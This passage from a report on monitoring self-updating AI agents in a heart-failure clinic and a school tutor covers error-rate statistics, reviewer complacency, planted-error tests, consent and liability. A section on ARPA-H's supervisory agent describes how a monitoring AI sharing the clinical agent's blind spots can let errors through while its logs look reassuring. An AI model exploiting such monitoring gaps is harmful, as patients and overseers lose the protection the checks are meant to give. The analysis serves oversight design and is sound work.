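| The agent's own updates | Lessons drafted, merged and deleted each week, by subject, and how often the agent retrieves each one | New strategies and prompt changes, and notes that mention a pupil's mood or family |

A single accuracy score wouldn't distinguish a clumsy phrase from a dangerous dose. Experts advising the MHRA preferred a scale that combines how often errors happen with how serious they are. Some wanted transcription software to make fewer than one error in 100, but clinicians admitted that they couldn't guarantee that accuracy themselves. The clinic should therefore measure its staff's error rate before introducing the agent, so that it can compare the agent's errors with theirs.

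A model can behave outside its intended purpose without any prompting from users. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), a collection of the makers' own accounts, says that one of TORTUS's safeguards had little effect on real consultation notes because it blocks attempts to push the software beyond its purpose, and clinicians rarely made any. Another safeguard, which removes invented content, reduced out-of-scope passages from 2.9% to 1.3% of the text in real notes. Monitors therefore need to read what the agent produces as well as what people ask it.

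Memory can also change what a product does. The MHRA discusses a weight-loss assistant from the company Numan that remembers users' symptoms and test results. As this record grows, personal advice can turn into medical monitoring without anyone changing the product's stated purpose. The algebra tutor could similarly end up monitoring a child's mental health if its notes on frustration accumulated.

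The agent's own updates are the earliest evidence, because reviewers can read a lesson before it affects anyone. The heart-failure agent drafts about 200 lessons a week. If four of them usually suggest postponing a test and one week 20 do, someone should find out why. After release, how often the agent retrieves each lesson also matters. A lesson retrieved in a third of all cases has become a general rule, even if it wasn't intended as one.

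### Forty weeks to notice a doubling

Suppose serious errors reach patients in 1 case per 1,000, and the rate rises to 2. The number of cases the clinic needs in order to notice is approximately

n = (1.645√p₀ + 0.84√p₁)² / (p₁ − p₀)²,

where p₀ is the old rate and p₁ the new one. The 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, in a test that looks only for a rise, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real one. With p₀ = 0.001 and p₁ = 0.002, n is about 8,000. At 200 cases a week, that takes 40 weeks. By then the clinic would expect 16 serious errors instead of eight.

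An agent that updated itself weekly would have changed 40 times in that period. Each version would have handled 200 cases, and even at the doubled rate about two versions in three would have caused no serious error, so nobody could tell from the error count which version was at fault.

The estimate also assumes that the clinic learns of every serious error. If it learns of only half, it needs 16,000 cases. If the error rate doubles only among frail patients, who make up one case in ten, the clinic needs 8,000 cases from this group, which would take almost eight years to collect.

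A sequential chart improves on this by checking the evidence continuously instead of waiting for a fixed total. One common type, the cumulative sum chart, keeps a running score. For the clinic's rates, each serious error adds 1 point and each week of 200 cases subtracts 0.29, but the score never falls below zero. The weekly deductions cancel the points from errors that are far apart, while several errors close together raise the score to the alarm level.

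| Alarm level | Average time between false alarms | Average time to notice a doubling | Average time to notice a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 2 years | 18 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 4 points | 5 years | 27 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 5 points | 11 years | 35 weeks | 3 weeks |

The chart's main advantage is that it detects a tenfold rise quickly. For a doubling, much of the time saved compared with 40 weeks comes from accepting more false alarms. With the alarm set at 5 points, the risk of a false alarm over 40 weeks is close to the original 5%, but the average delay is still 35 weeks. A clinic might reasonably choose 3 points anyway, since a false alarm every two years means a few days of reading cases.

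### What pooling and early warnings can recover

Thirty clinics with 200 cases a week each would together reach 8,000 cases in less than ten days. As with pooled tests, the clinics must treat similar patients. They must also run the same version and count errors in the same way.

A clinic can also pool error data from successive versions of its own agent. The combined error rate shows whether the whole process of learning, testing and release is getting worse, contrary to the assurance case, but it doesn't identify which version is bad. If one version in ten has ten times the usual error rate, the average nearly doubles, just as it would if every version's error rate had nearly doubled.

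Statisticians sometimes use partial pooling, which moves each version's estimated error rate towards the average of the others. Suppose the earlier versions are given the weight of 2,000 cases with two serious errors, and a new version makes two serious errors in its first 200 cases. The new version's own rate is 10 per 1,000, but its pooled estimate is (2 + 2) / (2,000 + 200), or 1.8 per 1,000. Pooling helps staff avoid overreacting to bad luck, but it would also underestimate the errors caused by a sudden, real fault, because it assumes that new versions resemble old ones. Staff should therefore investigate every serious error individually, whatever the pooled estimate.

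Early-warning measures count events that are more common than harm and tend to precede it, such as proposals that a pharmacist would have corrected. If these rise from 5% to 10% of cases, reviewing about 150 cases is enough to detect the change, with the same error limits as before. But when the pharmacist checks only one proposal in ten, 150 reviews take seven or eight weeks. Nurses see every proposal, so a rise in their corrections could show up within a week, but only if they are still reading carefully.

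The clinic can keep the validated version running in shadow mode to find out whether a drop in performance comes from the updates or from a change in the patients. If only the current version gets worse, the updates are the likely cause. If both get worse, the clinic should look for drift in the patient population. The clinic can no longer make this comparison once the supplier withdraws the old model.

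### When a correct warning looks wrong

Outcomes can mislead as evidence of an agent's accuracy because the agent influences them. Suppose an agent warns that 100 patients are at risk of dangerous potassium levels, and 30 of them would be admitted to hospital if their treatment didn't change. Doctors act on the warnings, and only five patients are admitted. Someone who judges the warnings by admissions alone will conclude that 95 were false, although 25 of those 95 prevented an admission.

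An agent that learned from these results would warn less often. Admissions would then rise, and its remaining warnings would look more accurate because fewer doctors had acted in time. The feedback can also make bad advice look good. If the agent proposes fast dose increases mainly for stronger patients, they may do well despite the speed, and the agent will record that raising doses quickly was the reason.

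There are several ways to reduce the problem, each with a limit:

- The clinic can check a warning against something measured before treatment, such as a repeat potassium test on the same day. Many warnings have no such test.
- It can record what staff did after each warning and compare the patients they treated with those they didn't. But doctors tend to ignore warnings that look wrong to them, so the two groups differ from the start.
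- It can assign patients at random, keeping one in ten on the validated version, for example. Nobody could ethically withhold a warning about dangerous potassium, but the clinic could vary the timing of a reminder. With 20 comparison cases a week, this suits common outcomes like blood pressure better than rare ones like death.
- Statisticians can estimate what would have happened without treatment, provided that staff recorded their reasons for treating. No calculation can correct for a reason that nobody wrote down.

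In the meantime, the agent should not learn from outcomes automatically. A pharmacist who reads a draft lesson alongside its source case can see that the patient stayed well because someone stopped a drug.

### Thresholds that mean something to patients

A monitor also needs a threshold at which someone has to act, and statistical significance is a poor guide to setting it. Across 30 clinics with 24,000 cases a month, a rise in edited proposals from 5.0% to 5.5% would be statistically significant but might not matter to any patient. If serious errors doubled at one clinic, the increase would be very important but would take most of a year to reach significance. The MHRA found this gap between detectable and important changes across the products in the AI Airlock.

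It is hard to set a threshold when the right answer is often unknown, as with Eye2Gene. This software, still a research product, uses retinal scans to predict which of 63 genes is likely to have caused a patient's inherited eye disease. Genetic testing would normally confirm the prediction, but testing is inconclusive in over 40% of cases, according to the makers' account published by the MHRA. Nobody can tell whether the software has become less accurate for those patients. A fall in accuracy measured among the other patients might not apply to them, since patients whose gene is easy to identify may differ from the rest.

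The diseases are also rare, so any one hospital sees few patients and may wait a long time for their results. Delegates at the MHRA's workshop concluded that makers should define their warning signals before release. A fixed set of test cases would help, but it becomes less representative as the product covers more genes, and replacing it changes the standard everyone uses to judge performance.

The MHRA reports that Octopath, software from University College London that analyses slides of cancer tissue, detected about 91% of what it should. The rate varied notably from week to week, which the developers attributed to changes in the patients. The software would meet a rule requiring 90% on average, although its rate would fall well below that in some weeks. The developers suggested that instability itself could trigger a new evaluation. Evaluators would first have to rule out chance, because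 with 100 positive cases a week, software with a true detection rate of 91% would routinely have weekly rates anywhere from 85% to 97%.

Octopath's reference standard was also in doubt. The developers said Octopath found 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did, and molecular staining supported a high proportion of its detections. A monitor that measured only agreement with pathologists would record a correct detection as an error if the pathologists had missed it. The developers suggested, for discussion only, letting biological evidence override human consensus. Clinicians at the workshop asked for a few trusted measures they could act on rather than a long list of accuracy figures.

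For the heart-failure clinic, a useful threshold would specify an error count and the action it triggers. For example, two serious errors within 300 cases could trigger a return to the previous version for every patient. At the old rate of 1 serious error per 1,000 cases, two or more would occur by chance in fewer than 4% of 300-case periods, compared with 80% at a rate of 10 per 1,000. A single missed dangerous potassium level should prompt an investigation. Regulators have not yet decided how much monitoring to require, and MHRA's *AI Airlock* page invites applications for a third phase that will focus on surveillance after release.

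### When reviewers stop looking closely

Serious errors can rise from 1 to 2 per 1,000 even if the agent doesn't change. If the agent makes four dangerous proposals per 1,000 and nurses stop three of them, one gets through. If the nurses become less careful and stop only two, the error rate doubles.

The MHRA advises makers to assume that human review may weaken over a product's life. Users are more tempted to stop checking when the software is better. In real use, 98.9% of the content in TORTUS's notes was accurate by its maker's measure, so a clinician who reads carefully will usually find nothing wrong. Delegates at the MHRA's workshop attributed overreliance to the software, the workplace and the pressure of work rather than to the failings of individual users.

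They discussed two signals that software can collect automatically: how long a person spends on each review and how often they give feedback. The team behind Safe Summarisation, the NHS tool that summarises patients' records, looked at a third signal, edit depth, which is the number of changes a clinician makes before accepting a summary. A dashboard in a related project plotted the average and spread of edit depth over many summaries.

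The team acknowledges in its account for the MHRA that edit depth is ambiguous. It may fall because the summaries have improved or because clinicians are tired or too trusting, and it may rise because the summaries have got worse. The dashboard detected one change to the model that users disliked, but the team ran out of time for the test it had planned and hasn't shown that the dashboard can detect overreliance. The team also found that ratings from 1 to 5 were not enough by themselves. Detailed records of what each clinician edits raise privacy questions.

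Review time has the same weakness. Ten seconds may be enough for a routine renewal but far too little for a patient with failing kidneys. The clinic could compare review times by risk. If nurses once spent 90 seconds on high-risk proposals and 20 on routine ones, and now spend 20 on both, they have probably stopped distinguishing between them.

Planted errors would be a more direct test. The clinic occasionally shows a nurse a proposal it knows is wrong, and the software blocks it if the nurse accepts. About 25 planted errors would usually be enough to detect a fall in the catch rate from 75% to 50%. At five a week, that takes five weeks instead of 40. Staff should know that the clinic does this, and engineers have to test the blocking thoroughly, because a planted error that reached a patient could cause harm.

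### Supervision by a second AI

The US Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) is funding a more ambitious approach. Its four-year, $62.7 million ADVOCATE programme will develop AI agents that care for heart-failure patients between visits, and a separate agent to supervise them. Unlike the clinic's agent in this example, ADVOCATE's clinical agents would talk to patients directly and could change some prescriptions without a clinician's approval.

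ARPA-H's call for proposals, *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), requires the supervisory agent to read what the patient says and what the clinical agent proposes, then estimate the accuracy of the proposal, the urgency of the case and the risk of acting or failing to act. The supervisory agent either lets the proposal through or sends it to a clinician. If the clinical agent's reasoning deteriorates, the supervisory agent can stop it and switch it to a safe mode.

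ARPA-H chose these teams in 2026:

| Role | Team | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical agent | Atman Health | A voice interface on top of a decision engine based on clinical evidence |
| Clinical agent | Tempus AI | An extension of its existing patient app, with continuous monitoring |
| Clinical agent | Updoc | A conversational model whose every proposed action must pass rules written by clinicians |
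| Supervisory agent | Stanford University | A filter for unusual outputs, then fixed rules, then an auditing agent that gives reasons for each claim it checks |
| Health systems | Duke University | Tests across five health systems and rural sites |
| Health systems | Kaiser Permanente | Deployment across 21 medical centres and more than 260 clinics, with shadow mode and randomised trials |

The main argument for a supervisory agent is scale. ARPA-H wants to remove the need for a clinician to approve every output, because half of US counties have no cardiologist. Software can examine every case at any hour, whereas the clinic's pharmacist checks one in ten, and it doesn't become less careful over time. It could also catch an error before the patient acts on it, which an error chart can't do. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, is less confident. Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump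 administration is creating clinical AI agents* quotes his concern about autonomous heart care "without clear physician oversight". Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who runs ADVOCATE, told the outlet that the supervisory agent would be the harder of the two agents to build.

The main technical objection is that both agents may make the same mistakes. The targets in ARPA-H's call help show how much this matters. After two years, the clinical agent should make serious errors in fewer than 3% of cases, and the supervisory agent should judge its accuracy correctly more than 95% of the time. Suppose 30 of 1,000 proposals contain serious errors, and the supervisory agent catches 95% of these and clears 95% of sound proposals. It would miss one or two serious errors and send about 48 sound proposals to clinicians, so most of its alerts would be false.

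That calculation treats the two agents' mistakes as unrelated. If ten of the 30 errors come from a misconception that both agents share, the supervisory agent lets all ten through, plus one of the other 20. The number of serious errors that reach patients then rises from one or two to 11, while the supervisory agent's logs still look reassuring.

An experiment with Safe Summarisation shows how this can happen. The team's account for the MHRA describes using a language model to grade the summaries and plotting the grades on a control chart over four simulated weeks. Halfway through, the researchers introduced a disease that neither the summarising model nor the grading model had encountered, but the grades didn't change. The summarising model coped partly by guessing from context, and the grading model had no more information about the disease than the summarising model did. The grades for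 completeness fell only when the researchers removed the symptoms and other context from the patients' notes.

This was one small test on synthetic records, and the first result may partly mean that the summaries were still good. But the team concluded that the grading model, like the other model, failed to detect changes in the input. The team recommended monitoring incoming records for anything unfamiliar and collecting users' feedback quickly.

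ARPA-H requires the teams to develop and train the supervisory agent independently of the clinical ones, partly to stop it from simply agreeing with them. But both kinds of agent will build on existing foundation models, draw on records from the same health systems and learn from feedback from the same clinical teams. If those clinicians tend to undertreat older women, both agents could learn that pattern as normal.

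Stanford's fixed rules and Updoc's clinician-written ones should help, because a rule about the maximum dose doesn't depend on a language model's output. Health systems could also have clinicians read a random sample of the proposals that the supervisory agent cleared, since the errors it misses trigger no alerts. Testers could plant errors for it to catch, as the clinic might for its nurses. The supervisory agent needs a validated version and a change plan too. If it learns from feedback and its alerts become rarer, either the clinical agent has improved or the supervisory agent has become less sensitive.

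Results will take some time. The call schedules a test on synthetic patients from the ninth month and a comparison with cardiologists from the 21st, and weaker teams may drop out after each. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will carry out the independent evaluation. In the last phase, which lasts 15 months, health systems will randomly assign patients to the agents or to usual care and compare hospital admissions, emergency visits, cardiovascular deaths and serious adverse events. Random assignment avoids the problem that a warning can look wrong because acting on it prevented the predicted event. Under the call, the agents are expected to receive updates based on feedback. If they change during the trial, it will measure a series of versions rather than a single one.

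### Delayed tests for the tutor

A school can't rely on the tutor's own records, because practice scores can rise while unaided exam results fall, as they did with GPT Base in Turkey. It needs a test that pupils take without AI help some weeks after the topic ends. For the algebra tutor, the specification might be:

- Pupils sit a ten-minute paper test in class four weeks after finishing a topic, with no phones or computers.
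- Teachers write the questions and keep them out of the tutor's reach. Half resemble the practice problems and half use the same skill in an unfamiliar form.
- Pupils who are absent take the test the following week, since those who struggle may be more likely to miss it.
- Markers don't know which version of the tutor a pupil used.

The results need a comparison group, because a harder topic or a good teacher could explain any change. The school could randomly give half its classes the current version and half the original approved one. But with 900 pupils, it could rule out only a drop of more than about 8 percentage points, as with tests before release.

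Swapping the groups for the next topic would make better use of the same pupils, because every class would use both versions and each pupil's results could be compared across them. If results on the two topics correlate at 0.5, the school could rule out a drop of more than about 4 points. The gain is smaller if a habit formed with one version, such as asking for the first step, carries over to the next topic.

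This comparison can't reveal a fault that both versions share. To find out whether the tutor helps at all, a school would need some classes to study a topic with only books and a teacher. It might do that once a year and use the easier comparison between versions the rest of the time.

If a topic takes three weeks and the test comes four weeks later, the results arrive after seven weeks. By then the half-term is over and the maker may have released another version. The school could ask the maker to keep each version for a full term. A five-question quiz every Friday, taken without help, would give an early warning. Each month, a teacher could also send the tutor a worrying message from a test account to check that it still reaches a member of staff.

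## Consent and notice for patients, pupils and parents

A school that compares two versions of its tutor has to give some pupils one version and some the other. Their parents may want to know whether anyone asked for consent. A heart-failure patient might want to know the same about the lesson the agent drafted after her last visit.

### Use, learning and early release

One signature often has to cover three permissions. Use means being treated or taught with the system. Learning means letting the system change itself with data from one's own case. Early release means getting a variant that has passed tests on past records or simulated users but is unproven on real people. A patient may want the agent's advice but not want to be among the first to receive a new variant.

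| Permission | Heart-failure agent | Algebra tutor | If the person refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | The agent proposes her medication changes and a nurse approves them | The tutor sets his practice and gives hints | The nurse works from the written protocol; the pupil gets the same exercises on paper |
| Learning | The agent drafts a lesson from her case | The tutor uses his answers to revise hints for everyone | The agent still advises her but drafts no lesson; the tutor keeps notes for his lessons only |
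| Early release | She is one of the one in ten who get a new batch of lessons first | His class tries new hints before the others | Both stay on the current version |

These choices only matter if the software can carry them out. If an agent writes a lesson after every case, patients can't refuse learning without also refusing use. An assurer can check that the two are separate by marking a test patient as having refused learning, running a case and confirming that no draft lesson appears in the queue. Facts needed for the patient's own care, such as a new allergy, count as use rather than learning.

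### Why an old signature may not cover a new version

People consent to what someone has described to them. If a patient agreed to the agent in March and the clinic has since added 50 lessons a month for six months, she is getting advice shaped by 300 lessons that didn't exist when she signed.

Hospitals constantly change their equipment, staff and guidelines without asking patients again, and it is fair to treat small changes to an agent the same way. The comparison is much less convincing when a change affects something the patient relied on. The UK Supreme Court's 2015 Montgomery judgment requires doctors to tell patients about risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. The case was about childbirth, so applying its test to software is an extrapolation, but the test is useful. Few patients would care about a new screen layout, but many would if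 nurses stopped checking small dose changes.

The clinic can also ask patients to agree to an update process instead of a particular version. The process might be monthly updates within stated limits, with a nurse approving every proposal. The patient's consent then covers later versions more convincingly, provided they stay within the limits. A sentence such as "we may improve the service from time to time" sets no limits, so the patient learns almost nothing about what she is accepting. The makers of Tessa and the charity that offered it had a similar problem when they disagreed about whether their contract allowed generative AI.

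### Asking again, giving notice or delegating

**Fresh consent for material changes** gives each person a real choice and forces the clinic to explain what is different. But in a clinic with 600 patients, a five-minute conversation with each would take 50 hours, and if the clinic did this every month, patients would learn to sign without listening. Those who refused or didn't reply would keep the version they had, so after a year the clinic could be running 13 versions at once. Someone also has to decide which changes are material, and the maker has an interest in deciding that few are.

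Under **broad consent with notice**, people consent once, are then told about each update, and can leave. This suits frequent small changes, but people who don't object may simply not have read the notice. It also fits poorly with what people say they want. In a study of sharing health data for AI, the University of Oxford reports that participants saw consent as a foundation for trust and wanted clear, specific information.

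A representative panel of patients and clinicians could decide for everyone. Its members would have time to read the test results and ask how frail patients fared, which a one-page notice wouldn't include. But they may be healthier and more confident than the patients most at risk, and a majority can accept a danger that falls on a few. The panel also needs the power to block an update, which Utah's medical licensing board lacked in the prescription-renewal trial.

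The public may prefer a combination of these. Ipsos' *Understanding how the public feel decisions should be made* describes four online workshops in which 47 people compared individual, collective and delegated decisions about access to health data for AI research, and often suggested combining them. For the heart-failure clinic, a sensible combination would be for a panel to review every batch and for all patients to get a notice. The clinic would ask for fresh consent when a change reduces human checking, uses data for a new purpose or otherwise falls outside the plan that patients agreed to. It should always ask patients separately whether they agree to early release.

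Refusals will also affect what the agent learns. UKAuthority's *Most people support sharing health data for AI* reports polling in which 16% of people in the highest social group, and 39% in the lowest, were unhappy for any of their health data to be used to develop AI. If equal numbers of patients came from these two groups and everyone who was unhappy refused, the lowest group would supply 42% of the cases the agent learns from, instead of half. This imbalance is a reason to test updates separately on groups that contribute few cases and to find out why people in those groups refuse, but not to override their refusals.

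### When learning becomes research

Research on patients usually needs independent ethical review, but routine checks on a service don't. In the UK, the distinction depends mainly on purpose. The Health Research Authority (2017), which oversees health research in England, defines research as an attempt to derive "generalisable or transferable" new knowledge with sound methods. The authority's guidance, *Understanding the difference between research and non-research activities*, explains that research results are meant to be extrapolated or applied to a different setting. A service evaluation is done solely to define or judge current care.

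A clinic that counts how often its nurses edit the agent's proposals is evaluating its service. If the maker collects lessons from that clinic and sends them to 29 others, it is applying knowledge in different settings, which looks more like research. Randomly assigning patients to two versions to find out which is better looks even more like research. The authority's guidance for organisations adopting AI, *Step 5*, also counts "technology development activities" as research that needs prior approval. On a broad reading, that could cover everything a self-evolving agent does.

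*Is my project research?* explains that the authority exempts service evaluations because they are a normal part of running a service, so health and care teams are responsible for assessing them. This makes sense when the team designed the activity, but less so when a supplier's software varies what patients get according to a rule the team has never seen.

In its September 2026 statement, *HRA welcomes new recommendations on AI regulation in healthcare*, the Health Research Authority called for greater clarity about when AI-related activities are research. Its chief executive, Matt Westmore, referred to "increasingly blurred boundaries between research, innovation and clinical care". *NHS release 2-year plan for AI-powered innovation in health research* (2026), from the diagnostics trade body BIVDA, reports that the authority will update its guidance on what counts as research.

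Whether the work is classed as research also affects who must assess data protection. Gilbert et al. (2025) explain that the sponsor of a research project is the data controller, the body legally responsible for the data, and carries out one data protection impact assessment for all sites. When the same work counts as service evaluation or clinical use, each healthcare provider is responsible, so 30 clinics might need 30 assessments of the same agent.

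Bioethicists have argued for years about whether the line between research and care is in the right place. In 2013 Ruth Faden, Nancy Kass and colleagues argued that this distinction is a poor guide to risk, since a doctor can try an unproven approach without review while a low-risk comparison of two standard treatments needs committee review. For learning health systems, which routinely use the care of today's patients to improve the care of later ones, they proposed judging research and care by a common set of obligations, including avoiding extra burdens and reducing health inequalities. They also thought patients have some duty to contribute to learning. That duty is easier to defend in a public health service than when a company keeps the improved product. Critics also worry that relabelling research as learning removes an independent check.

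In spring 2017 the publisher Pearson added motivational messages to some versions of MyLab Programming, its software for introductory programming courses, and randomly assigned colleges to different versions. Education Week (2018) reports that the experiment involved 9,298 students at 165 American institutions, and that Pearson did not ask the students or their colleges for consent. Pearson disclosed the experiment at a research conference in 2018.

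Some students read messages saying that programming takes practice, such as "no one is born a great programmer". Others read that some people had tried a question 26 times. Students who saw no such messages attempted 212 problems, compared with 174 for those told about practice and 156 for those told about repeated tries. But the students told about practice finished more of the problems they started and were more likely to solve ones they had first got wrong. Pearson's Kristen DiCerbo said that differences in how instructors used the software may have contributed to the results.

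DiCerbo described the experiment as part of product improvement, and Pearson later told Education Week that it was a "relatively minor product update". That description has some merit, because a company that changes its wording without measuring the effect learns less and may do more harm. But Pearson's own paper called the work a randomised controlled trial and presented it as a contribution to the scientific literature. That is research under the Health Research Authority's definition, although the definition doesn't bind an American publisher. The results also undermine the defence that only the wording changed, since encouraging messages may have led students to attempt fewer problems.

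A self-evolving tutor could run such experiments every week without anyone writing a paper. The bandit that picks a hint at random one time in ten already compares methods on children. A definition based on purpose can miss this, because school leaders only meant to buy a tutor. A safer rule is to ask for ethical review, or at least a written opinion on whether it is necessary, whenever software varies what people receive to test which version works better.

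### Children and the tool they can't refuse

A parent usually gives legal consent for a child, who may also give assent, meaning the agreement of someone too young to consent alone. A 13-year-old can understand "the tutor will try two kinds of hint to see which helps". If a parent agrees to the agent's learning or early release but the pupil doesn't, the school should accept the pupil's refusal, because neither is necessary for the pupil's education.

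The main laws on children's data say little about updates as such:

| Law | Whom it protects | Main terms | What it leaves open for a changing tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA), amended 2025 | Children under 13 | Notice and verifiable parental consent before an online service collects, uses or discloses personal information; parents can have it deleted and stop further use | Whether each new disclosure for AI training needs its own consent |
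| US Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) | Pupils at schools that receive federal education funds; rights pass from parent to student at 18 | Written consent before a school discloses identifiable records, with exceptions, including one for suppliers that do the school's work under its direct control | Whether improving a product for other schools is still the school's work |
| EU and UK General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Everyone, with extra protection for children | Consent must be free, specific and easy to withdraw; for online services offered directly to children, a parent consents below 16, or below a lower age of at least 13 that a country sets (13 in the UK) | Schools often rely on a legal basis other than consent |

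Most of the algebra tutor's pupils are too old for COPPA, but a year group that turns 13 during the school year will include some 12-year-olds. The Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) gave most companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with its amendments. Morrison Foerster's *COPPA Rule Updates Are Here (for Now)* explains that a company needs separate parental consent to disclose a child's information to third parties for training AI, because the commission doesn't regard this as integral to a service. The tutor's maker could therefore need this consent to pass 12-year-olds' conversations to its language-model supplier for training.

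The commission has long let schools authorise collection on parents' behalf, but Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2025* (2025) notes that it left this out of the amended rule to avoid a conflict with expected changes to FERPA. PIPC, in *Webinar on New COPPA Rule and PIPC's Initial Thoughts*, calls that a "flimsy excuse" that leaves schools and parents uncertain. PIPC also argues that without school consent, parents would have to judge complicated data risks alone.

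None of this solves the problem of a tool the school requires. A parent who can refuse only by having the child sit out the lesson has little choice. European law treats consent as doubtful when a public authority has power over the person it is asking. State schools therefore usually rely on their public task of educating children, which gives families a right to notice and to object but not a veto. These schools should tell families that the tutor is part of the course, offer the same work on paper without a penalty, and use consent forms only for learning and early release, which pupils can refuse without leaving the lesson.

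### Withdrawing after a case has become a lesson

The woman whose damaged blood sample gave a false potassium reading might tell the clinic in October that she no longer wants the agent to learn from her. Staff can delete the lesson from her case if it is still waiting in the monthly queue, but withdrawal is more complicated if the clinic adopted the lesson in July.

By then the lesson might read, "Check for a laboratory comment about sample damage before acting on a high potassium result." It contains nothing about the patient. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier use unlawful. The right to erasure covers personal data, and a sentence that nobody can link to her is no longer personal data. A lesson that mentioned her age, rare second illness and the week of her visit would be different, because staff at a small clinic might recognise her.

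Deleting the lesson could also harm other patients if the lesson prevents a dangerous mistake. Deletion is a reviewed change in the clinic's plan, so the agent would first have to pass its tests without the lesson. Even if the clinic cut only the link to her record, a pharmacist could no longer compare the lesson with its source. If engineers had used her case to train the model's weights, deleting the record would not change the model.

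If the patient withdraws, the clinic can still promise to draft no more lessons from her visits, delete those not yet adopted, and remove any detail in adopted lessons that could identify her. If a lesson rests on her case alone, the pharmacist will look for another source or propose removing it from the next batch. General lessons that many cases support will stay. The clinic should explain this to patients before they agree, because "you can withdraw at any time" suggests that everything can be undone.

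COPPA lets parents have the information collected from their child deleted, but a general tutoring strategy derived from it, such as "ask a question before showing a step", probably isn't the child's information any more.

### What the public asked for in 2026

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent body that advises the MHRA, drew on workshops that Ipsos ran for the Health Foundation in March and April 2026 with 78 people from York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff. According to Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities*, participants put accuracy first and generally expected AI to be at least as good as a relevant clinician who had enough time. They also wanted human oversight, stricter rules for riskier uses, and continuous monitoring with regulators able to intervene. They valued speed, but only once accuracy and oversight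 were assured. In *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care*, Thornton, Gardner and colleagues (2026) describe this as support that depends on strong safeguards.

*Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) reports that people want to know when AI is part of their care, and the commission has recommended an "expectation to be informed". Other groups asked for more control. The South West Clinical Senate's *Citizens' Assembly AI- CA Views* (2026) lists a consistent process for opting in and out among the improvements people want. National Voices, a coalition of health charities, held workshops with young people, carers and people with learning disabilities, who said that AI must not reduce patient choice.

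Ipsos's key findings don't cover consent to updates, so they don't show which consent model the public would prefer. They do suggest what a notice should contain. People who put accuracy and oversight first will care more about how the new version did in tests and who still checks it than about how its memory works.

### Two sample notices

The heart-failure clinic might send this before a limited release:

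> **A change to the AI system that helps plan your medicines**
>
> Our clinic uses an AI system to suggest changes to heart-failure medicines. From 2 November, one patient in ten will get suggestions from an updated version, which has new guidance about when to increase a dose, drawn from earlier patients' care. The updated version did better than the current one in tests on past cases, but we don't yet know whether patients will do better. A nurse and a pharmacist will check every suggestion during this stage. We will include you only if you say yes. You can also ask us to plan your medicines without the system, or not to use your care to improve it. None of these choices will affect your place at the clinic. If we have already turned your care into general guidance, we may not be able to remove that guidance, but we will remove anything that could identify you. If you feel faint or unwell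 after a dose change, call the clinic on the number below straight away. You can use the same number to ask questions or tell us your choice.

The school could address its notice to pupils and send a copy to parents:

> **Your algebra tutor is changing**
>
> After half-term, two classes will try a new version of the tutor that asks you a question before it shows you the first step. Practice may feel harder. We want to find out whether it helps you solve equations on your own, so there will be a short paper test, which won't count towards your grade, four weeks after the topic ends. If you're in one of these classes, we'll give you the new version only if you and a parent both say yes. We'll also need a yes from both of you before the company can use your answers to improve the tutor for other pupils. If either of you doesn't reply, we'll treat that as a no. The tutor is part of the course,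 but you can do the same exercises on paper and your teacher will mark them. Your teacher can still see your work in the tutor and will still get an alert if you write something worrying. If you change your mind later, we'll stop using new answers from you, but we can't take back a general teaching idea that came from many pupils' work. You can talk to your maths teacher if anything about the tutor seems wrong or upsets you.

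## Who answers for harm after a change

Suppose one of the two frail patients who fainted in July, a 79-year-old woman, broke her hip when she fell. She may later want compensation, or at least an explanation. By the time her lawyer writes to the clinic, it has rolled back the July version of the agent and adopted several newer ones. Someone has to rebuild the version that advised her before anyone can decide who was responsible.

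### Rebuilding the agent she met

A saved copy of the configuration isn't enough, because the proposal also depended on what the agent read and retrieved that day. The findings in this table are invented.

| What the log must contain | What it shows in her case |
|---|---|
| The version: a label for the whole configuration, including the supplier's exact model | She had July's version, which used the same model as June's |
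| The information the agent received, with times | It had last week's pulse of 72. That morning's reading of 54 reached the record an hour later |
| The lessons it retrieved, in their wording that day | One said that patients who feel well on a beta-blocker can double the dose after one week |
| Each tool call and its result | The dose check passed the proposal because the new dose was below the maximum |
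| What staff saw and did | The nurse and the pharmacist both approved. Their screen didn't show the date of the last increase |
| The origin of each lesson and who approved it | It came from a man of 52, and the pharmacist approved it without adding an age limit |
| The tests the version passed | They included frail patients, but none who had started the drug a week earlier |

As with the potassium lesson, engineers can then run the case repeatedly with and without the suspect lesson, on an isolated copy of the agent that can't write new lessons. Suppose the agent proposes doubling the dose in 19 of 20 runs under the original conditions, in one of 20 without the lesson, and in six of 20 with the lesson and the correct pulse. Removing the lesson or correcting the pulse would probably have prevented the proposal, so the lesson and the late pulse reading both contributed.

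The rerun can't show whether she would have fallen anyway. The June version would have proposed the same dose a week later, so a cardiologist has to judge whether waiting would have protected her. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) warns that claimants may struggle to prove what proper care would have achieved if nobody can replicate the output that appropriate use of the AI would have produced. A saved configuration makes replicating the output easier, though the result could help either side.

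Clyde & Co also recommend that clinicians who consult a chatbot record their prompt, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. Nurses who had to do this for 40 proposals a day would soon paste in the same sentence each time. The clinic could instead ask for a reason only when a proposal raises a dose or departs from the written protocol.

For the algebra tutor, the log should record the tutor's version, the notes on the pupil, the hints it showed, and whether each worrying message reached a teacher. Clinics and schools should also prevent the agent from learning from these logs, because they will include records of people who refused to have their data used this way.

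### What the EU's new directive changes

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Some guides still give 9 December, the date used before a correction in May 2026. Software counts as a product under Article 4(1), and the Directive's recitals extend this to software that runs in the cloud.

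Several provisions matter for an agent that keeps learning:

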